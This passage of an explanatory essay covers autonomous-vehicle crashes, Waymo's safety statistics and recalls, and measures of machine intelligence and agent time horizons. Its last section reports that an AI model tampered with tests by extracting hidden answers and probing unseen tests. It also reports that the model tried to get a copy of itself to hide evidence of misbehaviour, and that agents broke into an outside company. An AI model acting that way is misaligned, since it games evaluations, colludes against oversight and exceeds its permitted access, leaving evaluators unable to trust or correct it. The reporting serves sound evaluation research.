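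The method could still have led Uber's engineers to the wrong repair. Li and Yang count the forecasting of other road users' movements as part of the planner, which the method takes as given. The method would therefore not have identified the rule that discarded past positions as a fault, and the engineers might have tried to improve the classifier when keeping the old positions was probably easier. It would also have missed the suppressed braking, because by then perception was accurate enough for the planner to predict the collision.

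Exponent drew much the same distinction, without the formula, in its analysis of the San Francisco crash. The software kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian. Her location affected what the car did after the impact, but the lost classification didn't, because the collision response treated everything other than a vehicle alike.

The error about her location and the error in the map also had to occur together for the car to move off. If the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even after misclassifying the collision as a side impact. It would also have made an emergency stop if it had located her correctly, whatever the map showed. An engineer who tested each error separately might have found both harmless. Li and Yang's score compares the whole reported situation with the truth, so it could detect the combination, but only if someone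 thought to test a car with a person underneath it and used a planner that rated moving off as disastrous.

### The people around the cars

Uber relied on a human operator to make up for the software's limits. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

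She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. People are bad at watching for rare failures and tend to get worse as the failures become rarer, an effect called automation complacency. This can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips and its operator catches nine out of ten, so that one trip in 10,000 ends badly. If better software cuts the mistakes to one in 5,000 trips but the operator catches only four out of ten, the rate rises to 1.2 in 10,000.

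Uber had made this worse about five months before the crash by going from two people in each car to one. Other companies, including Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The division that built the car had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

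These facts support a third reading, that the crashes were organisational failures that no score of the car would have revealed. This is about half right for Tempe. No test of the software would show that the operator was watching television, but a simple test would have shown that the car couldn't cope with a person pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies acting as jaywalkers, while its software assigned no pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. The organisation's failure was that it knew about the hazard but neither fixed the software nor made sure that somebody was watching the road.

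The evidence that Cruise's organisation caused the dragging is much thinner, because neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent examined the company's safety processes. What the company did afterwards is well documented. By the next morning, before Cruise met the regulators, more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the woman. In the meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they didn't mention it because they expected officials to ask. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw only a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

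Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The law firm described Cruise's leaders as fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. It found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive, though it interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Luu, who summarized the firm's report, thought such conduct was normal in technology companies and that Cruise had probably been more open than most would be.

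Cruise had permission to run its other driverless cars in California for three weeks after the crash, until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

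## Driverless taxi fleets: narrow domains and rare accidents

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, fourteen months after the San Francisco crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept expanding. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

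This record is long enough to assess a driverless taxi's intelligence and safety separately. The car is hardly intelligent by the best-known general measure of machine intelligence.

### A good driver with a tiny score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. An agent's value V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which they cap at 1. The agent's score is

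Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of program halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

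Driving counts for almost nothing under this weighting. Suppose the coin game needs a program of 50 bits and city traffic needs one of only 1,000 bits, though a realistic simulation would need millions. The coin game then has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵, while perfect driving adds about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score. The car could play the coin game only if somebody connected its steering to the guesses, with left for no heads, straight on for one and right for two. If it always went straight on, it would be right half the time with fair coins, but only 18 per cent of the time with coins that land heads nine times in ten. With the biased coins, a short learning program would soon switch to guessing two and be right 81 per cent of the time.

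Legg and Hutter would accept this result, since they wanted to measure breadth. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. An operational design domain likewise fixes in advance most of what the car will face.

But the score is no use to a safety assessor. If perfect driving adds 10⁻³⁰¹, a car that crashes on every trip scores at most 10⁻³⁰¹ lower than one that drives perfectly.

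Legg and Hutter also accept that an intelligent choice can end badly. They imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes and nothing for answering no. By the 13th note an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but when he does, the stranger shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Some rare road accidents similarly follow an action that had nearly always worked before. If a car has crossed twelve puddles safely, there is some reason to expect the thirteenth to be shallow too, but it could be deep.

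### Objections to a single scale

The weights depend on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Someone could design a machine with a built-in traffic simulator that a one-bit program starts. City traffic would then have a weight of a half, and a perfect driver would score at least 0.5. For any two machines, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same environment differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines. That limit doesn't help much, since a difference of 1,000 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that any computable agent can come close to the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it. The usual reply is to insist on a simple machine, but someone still has to decide which machines are simple.

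François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task by adding enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had.

Waymo says its software has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, counting simulation. That is reassuring for a passenger, but by Chollet's measure it counts against the software, since a teenager learns to drive in a few thousand miles or less. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has also spent years learning to see, walk and guess what other people will do. A better test would be how much new mapping, data and engineering the software needs before it can drive in another city, which its mileage there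 doesn't show.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale could measure intelligence. They agree that general intelligence means achieving many goals in many environments, but think any way of listing and weighting them would be arbitrary. If a system's intelligence is 3.56 under one model, it will be very different under another that is equally plausible. They class self-driving software as narrow, since a car whose cameras pick up a chessboard can't make a legal move. People are narrow too, since we can't sense electric fields in water and most of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

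Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. Waymo's fleet arguably fits this description. It has 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than Waymo's estimate for human drivers, yet some of its cars have driven past stopped school buses with children nearby. In their view, such a mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, and doing one kind of task very well doesn't justify confidence that it will do another well. The fleet's record with pedestrians in general is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves near school buses.

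Another option is to give up generality and test only driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They call part of this procedure the "Driving Intelligence Test", although a crash rate measures safety, which is hard to separate from intelligence in a system with a single job.

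### How many miles without a death

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent at the human rate, so

n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

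RAND used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a one in 20 chance of causing none.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover RAND's distance. Waymo's fleet is now much larger. It had driven a total of 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and drove another 50.7 million in the next three months. At that rate, it could cover RAND's distance in about 16 months.

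Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although the total is close to RAND's figure. RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. The rate of 1.09 is also a national average that includes country roads and motorways, and it changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the required mileage would range from 214 million at the highest rate to 272 million at the lowest.

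A safe fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74 per cent chance. A death within those miles is therefore only weak evidence that a fleet is worse than human drivers.

The same formula applies to Sifakis's target of about one failure in 100 million hours. Confirming it with 95 per cent confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure. If Waymo's taxis average 15 miles an hour, they have driven about 18 million hours and would need another 21 years at their present pace to reach 300 million.

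It takes much less driving to show that a fleet misses the target. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries so far, or one every 6 million hours. If all three were the cars' own failures, the fleet is failing about 17 times as often as Sifakis would allow. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so their actual failure rate may be lower. Human drivers are much further from the target. Waymo estimates that they would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, or one every 310,000 hours.

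### The crash studies

Injury crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. The benchmark leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most.

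| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little from city to city, but San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times Phoenix's, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the estimate of how people drive. That estimate includes an adjustment for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, according to NHTSA, people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment, the overall benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the difference to 74 per cent, which is still large.

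There were 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark predicts, but this figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted. The usual 95 per cent interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. This range allows for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

The benefit also differs by type of crash. The taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes, and Waymo's summary doesn't show which vehicle was behind.

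The methods come from peer-reviewed work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. This is Waymo's own research, but the company also publishes the list of crashes and the mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with the national rate requires care with units. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the national rate of 1.9 makes the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

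Waymo's apparent safety advantage also depends on which outcomes are counted. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its public figures on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). Severe crashes matter most and are recorded more completely, but focusing on them also makes Waymo look better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 comparison of driverless and human crashes, cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes but only 55 per cent fewer police-reported ones.

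The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers took the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, for example, the researchers assumed that nobody would have called the police.

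Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare.

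Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, but neither company published its driverless mileage. Ten crashes would be a bad record over a million miles but a good one over 20 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But the mix doesn't show how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

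Critics also object to using the average human driver as a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* suggests comparing the taxis with new cars that have modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo had already made a similar comparison, using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for all human drivers and injury claims 92 per cent lower. Compared with recent cars, they were 86 and 90 per cent lower, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo knows of no reliable mileage figures for sober drivers alone, so nobody can yet calculate how much of the difference drunk driving explains.

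Quartz (2026) reports that the taxis drove only on city roads that Waymo had already mapped, a limit that more data from the same streets won't remove. The five cities also get very little snow. The studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on those streets, but they provide little evidence about how safe the cars would be in Detroit in January.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

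In autumn 2025 a Waymo taxi in Georgia drove around the front of a school bus while children were getting off. It passed the arm that keeps children from walking close to the front of the bus, then the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably occurred.

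The school district in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it would agree. Waymo declined because it believed its latest software had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

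Waymo filed a recall in December. In a software recall, the company formally admits a safety defect and updates the software, without any car returning to a garage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were about to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall.

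But the incidents continued. The NTSB is investigating cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

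The table lists this recall and four later ones.

| Recall | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on too soon | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed down for a flooded lane on a faster road, but didn't stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps while Waymo worked on the software |
| June 2026 | Entered a closed construction zone on a motorway and kept driving at speed | Restrictions on motorway driving |
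| November 2026 | Entered a closed motorway lane and continued along it | No motorway driving in the US for now |
| November 2026 | Followed a police officer's directions, then had a collision after something hid the officer | Software update |

The fleet's injury rate would hardly have revealed any of these faults. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. A car that passes a stopped school bus breaks an invariant but usually hits nobody, because the harm depends on whether a child steps out.

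The investigators are also looking at how a car drives before a hazard appears. A car can brake perfectly when it detects a child and still have been going too fast beforehand. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and the company reported minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove carefully enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

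In several of these cases, Waymo responded first by narrowing the operational design domain. By 20 April 2026, about two weeks before it filed the flood recall, the company had set tighter weather limits to keep the cars away from a hazard their software couldn't yet handle. California also barred the cars from its motorways in November 2026, after several had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A car that can no longer use the motorway is safer, but it reaches fewer destinations in fewer conditions, so it is less intelligent on any measure that counts environments.

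### What an update does to old evidence

Each software update changes how the car drives, which can make earlier accident statistics less informative. The change is usually much smaller than replacing all of a taxi company's human drivers would be. An update that only makes the car wait longer behind a school bus leaves its record with motorcyclists almost as informative as before, while a new perception system might affect every kind of crash.

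Waymo's published figures combine all its software versions. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that the newest miles carry the most weight because the fleet keeps growing. More than a third of its driverless miles date from the first half of 2026. Combining versions is reasonable for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but less helpful for deciding whether to release the next version.

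A large rise in injury crashes under a new version would show up quite quickly. In the 50.7 million miles of one recent quarter, human drivers would have had about 191 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, but only about half a death at RAND's rate. A version with twice the human death rate would still have about a one in three chance of getting through the quarter without a death.

Evidence about school buses came even faster, since there were nineteen violations in Austin in about three months, or roughly 1.5 a week. By the rule of 3/r, two school weeks without a violation would have shown that the rate had fallen. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it, but the district then counted five more violations, according to School Bus Fleet. By the same rule, having no violations since March 2026 would be strong evidence that the cars had improved, even allowing for the summer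 holidays. But Waymo's statement covers citations, and a violation that no camera or police officer recorded wouldn't lead to one.

Insurers face a similar problem when a fleet moves to a new city, and actuaries have a standard way of giving old evidence partial weight, which they call credibility:

estimate = Z × the fleet's own record + (1 − Z) × the benchmark,

where Z is between 0 and 1. If an insurer gives Waymo's record a weight of 0.8 in a new city with the same benchmark, the expected rate is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 3.77, or about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. The formula makes the assumption explicit, but somebody still has to judge how similar the new city or the new software is to the old.

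### What a safety case adds

Crash statistics are available only after a release, so a company needs another reason to believe that a new version is safe. It sets this out in a safety case, an argument with evidence for each step. Waymo's safety case aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" before its cars drive without a human driver. The company lists possible hazards, sets a standard for each, and tests every candidate version of the software against those standards. It later uses the crash record to check whether this process works.

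For school buses, the main claim in such an argument might be that a taxi never passes a bus with flashing lights. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the cameras recognise the lights in rain and low sun, that the car stays put until the lights stop flashing, and that no other rule makes it move off early. Each claim needs its own test. The cars in the December recall had often slowed or stopped for the bus, so evidence that they recognised it would not have revealed the fault. An engineer could have found it by checking what the cars did next.

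A safety case can also use evidence from crashes that did not involve the fleet. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This provides some evidence about deaths before the fleet has driven 275 million miles, but it depends on the accuracy of the simulation. The test also covered only dangers that people had created, so it left out some dangers in the recalls that no person would have created.

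The company that wants to release the software writes the safety argument, chooses the standards and runs most of the tests. Liu and colleagues propose independent testing partly for this reason, and their own tests found previously unknown dangerous situations for Autoware. It is hard for a company to notice that its list of tests omits a hazard, because the software can still pass every test on the list.

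The school-bus recall is a harder case because the hazard was well known by November 2025. Waymo had identified a cause, changed the software and judged the change sufficient. Most of the known incidents came after that change. NHTSA now has to find out whether the update failed to fix the original fault or the later incidents had other causes.

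## Language-model agents: long tasks, shortcuts and success rates

A driving system can pass a test that leaves out a hazard. A language-model agent, which writes commands and runs them on a computer, can also pass by tampering with the test. Because of this, a new OpenAI model received three very different scores in June 2026.

The scores were time horizons, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research institute. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. Unlike empowerment, it depends on which tasks the agent finishes.

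### Timing people, then testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Repairing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

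They hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people took one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. Each agent then had about eight attempts at each task. An automatic scorer compared every attempt with a threshold based on human performance, which made it a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results:

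P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed roughly like this in early 2025.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. The human times come from people who are new to the project. On repairs to METR's own software, Kwa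 and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore count as two and a half to nine hours.

As a measure of control, the time horizon has a clear target set, the results that reach the threshold, but it uses the time people take on a task instead of a baseline. Unlike optimisation power, it can therefore distinguish a subtraction from a hard logic problem. Human time is still only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI systems do long rote calculations quickly, yet fail at some simple spatial problems that people solve almost at once.

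The scores also depend on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. The new collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

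A shortage of long tasks most affects estimates for the newest agents. METR puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were few failures from which to judge its limit. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

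### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

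| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Well beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends from less than two working days to more than five working years.

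The figures differ so much partly because the curve turns moderate differences in success rate into large differences in time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. On a curve with a β of 1, those rates correspond to horizons of 3.4, 8 and 18.7 hours.

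All three ways of counting the cheating runs have faults. Counting them as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding them overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding bugs in METR's software, which is a real skill but not the one METR set out to measure.

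Measuring only whether the target was reached would still mean using the last rule, because the hidden tests pass either way. Dividing the achievement by the effort would probably favour the shortcut even more, since extracting an answer tends to be quicker than working it out. Yudkowsky counted this kind of flexibility as a strength, but METR would have scored a Kasparov win over Deep Blue as a loss if he had won by disabling the machine.

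Evaluators can narrow the target set to passing the tests by permitted means, but then they have to find out which means the agent used. METR searches the records of each run with language models and keywords, and several people check the runs that look suspicious. Any cheating they miss still counts as success. METR also believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

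Sol's rank against other models also depends on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

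The cheating is arguably more useful for judging safety than any of the three horizons. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate could therefore mean that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited METR to investigate.

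### Ability and effort

Agents also fail at tasks they might have been able to do. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, they judged that the model had given up too early in half of them. A success rate doesn't show whether an agent that failed lacked the skill or had it and didn't use it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second problem by itself. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

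(actual result − random result) / (best result within the agent's ability − random result),

where each result is an average over many attempts. This resembles the rescaled expected utility that MacDermott and his collaborators arrived at, except that it compares agents with their own potential.

In one task, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, which the agent can reduce by measuring again. If two randomly chosen blocks make a 15-centimetre tower, and an agent could reach 18 centimetres by measuring as well as it can but builds only 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. If another agent measures badly and could reach only 16.5 centimetres, but builds a tower of that height, its goal-directedness is 1, although its tower is lower.

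Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to find out what an agent could do. For example, they asked it only to estimate a block's height, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made the same errors. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with no more than five blocks in these tasks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only a step towards building a tower, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

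The measure assumes that a model that is good at each part of a task can do the whole task. A model might measure well and stack well but lose track of its measurements while stacking, and the formula would count this as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues considered one version of this problem, the decline in performance as a model's text gets longer, and found that it differed from what they were measuring. But they had to leave out models that reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the environment's replies.

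*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks ability rather than purpose. Its experiments first tested an agent's ability and then changed the environment in ways that left the task equally hard. The agent coped with those changes and with goals that were steps towards other goals, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The experiments also used simple programs, called probes, to test whether the model's internal activity contained information about the goal.

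More goal-directedness isn't necessarily safer. Everitt and colleagues say that an AI system would need to be highly goal-directed before it used unsafe or unethical means to reach a long-term goal. They add that many ethical principles depend on people pursuing goals only partly. For example, making money is good, but not by fraud. Sol's cheating would look highly goal-directed if the goal was to pass the hidden tests, but much less so if it was to solve the problem within the rules.

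### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would hand over a task that had a 50 per cent chance of failure. To estimate how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate, Ord tried the simplest possible assumption: an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of success is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. The longest task it can do with success rate p is

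h × ln p / ln ½.

For 80 per cent success, this comes to 0.32h, about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, because 0.8³ is close to a half. For 90 per cent it is about a seventh of that horizon, and for 99 per cent about a seventieth. Each further nine, as in 99.9 per cent, divides it by ten. An agent with Sol's 11.3-hour horizon could do 3.6-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, but only ten-minute tasks with 99 per cent.

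Ord calculated that the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon did, if horizons doubled every seven months. METR estimates that they have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which would cut the delay to a little over two years.

RAND also assumed a constant rate for fatal crashes, but per mile rather than per minute. An 11.3-hour half-life gives the agent about a 6 per cent chance of failing in each hour of human work, roughly six million times the rate Sifakis asks of safety-critical systems. The comparison is harsh because most of the agent's failures only leave a program unfinished.

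The table compares the 80 per cent horizons METR measured on its enlarged task set with those a constant failure rate would predict.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | Predicted 80 per cent horizon | Measured 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 19 min | 10 min |
| o3 | 121 min | 39 min | 24 min |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 69 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 103 min | 42 min |
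| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 350 min | 113 min | 90 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 231 min | 70 min |

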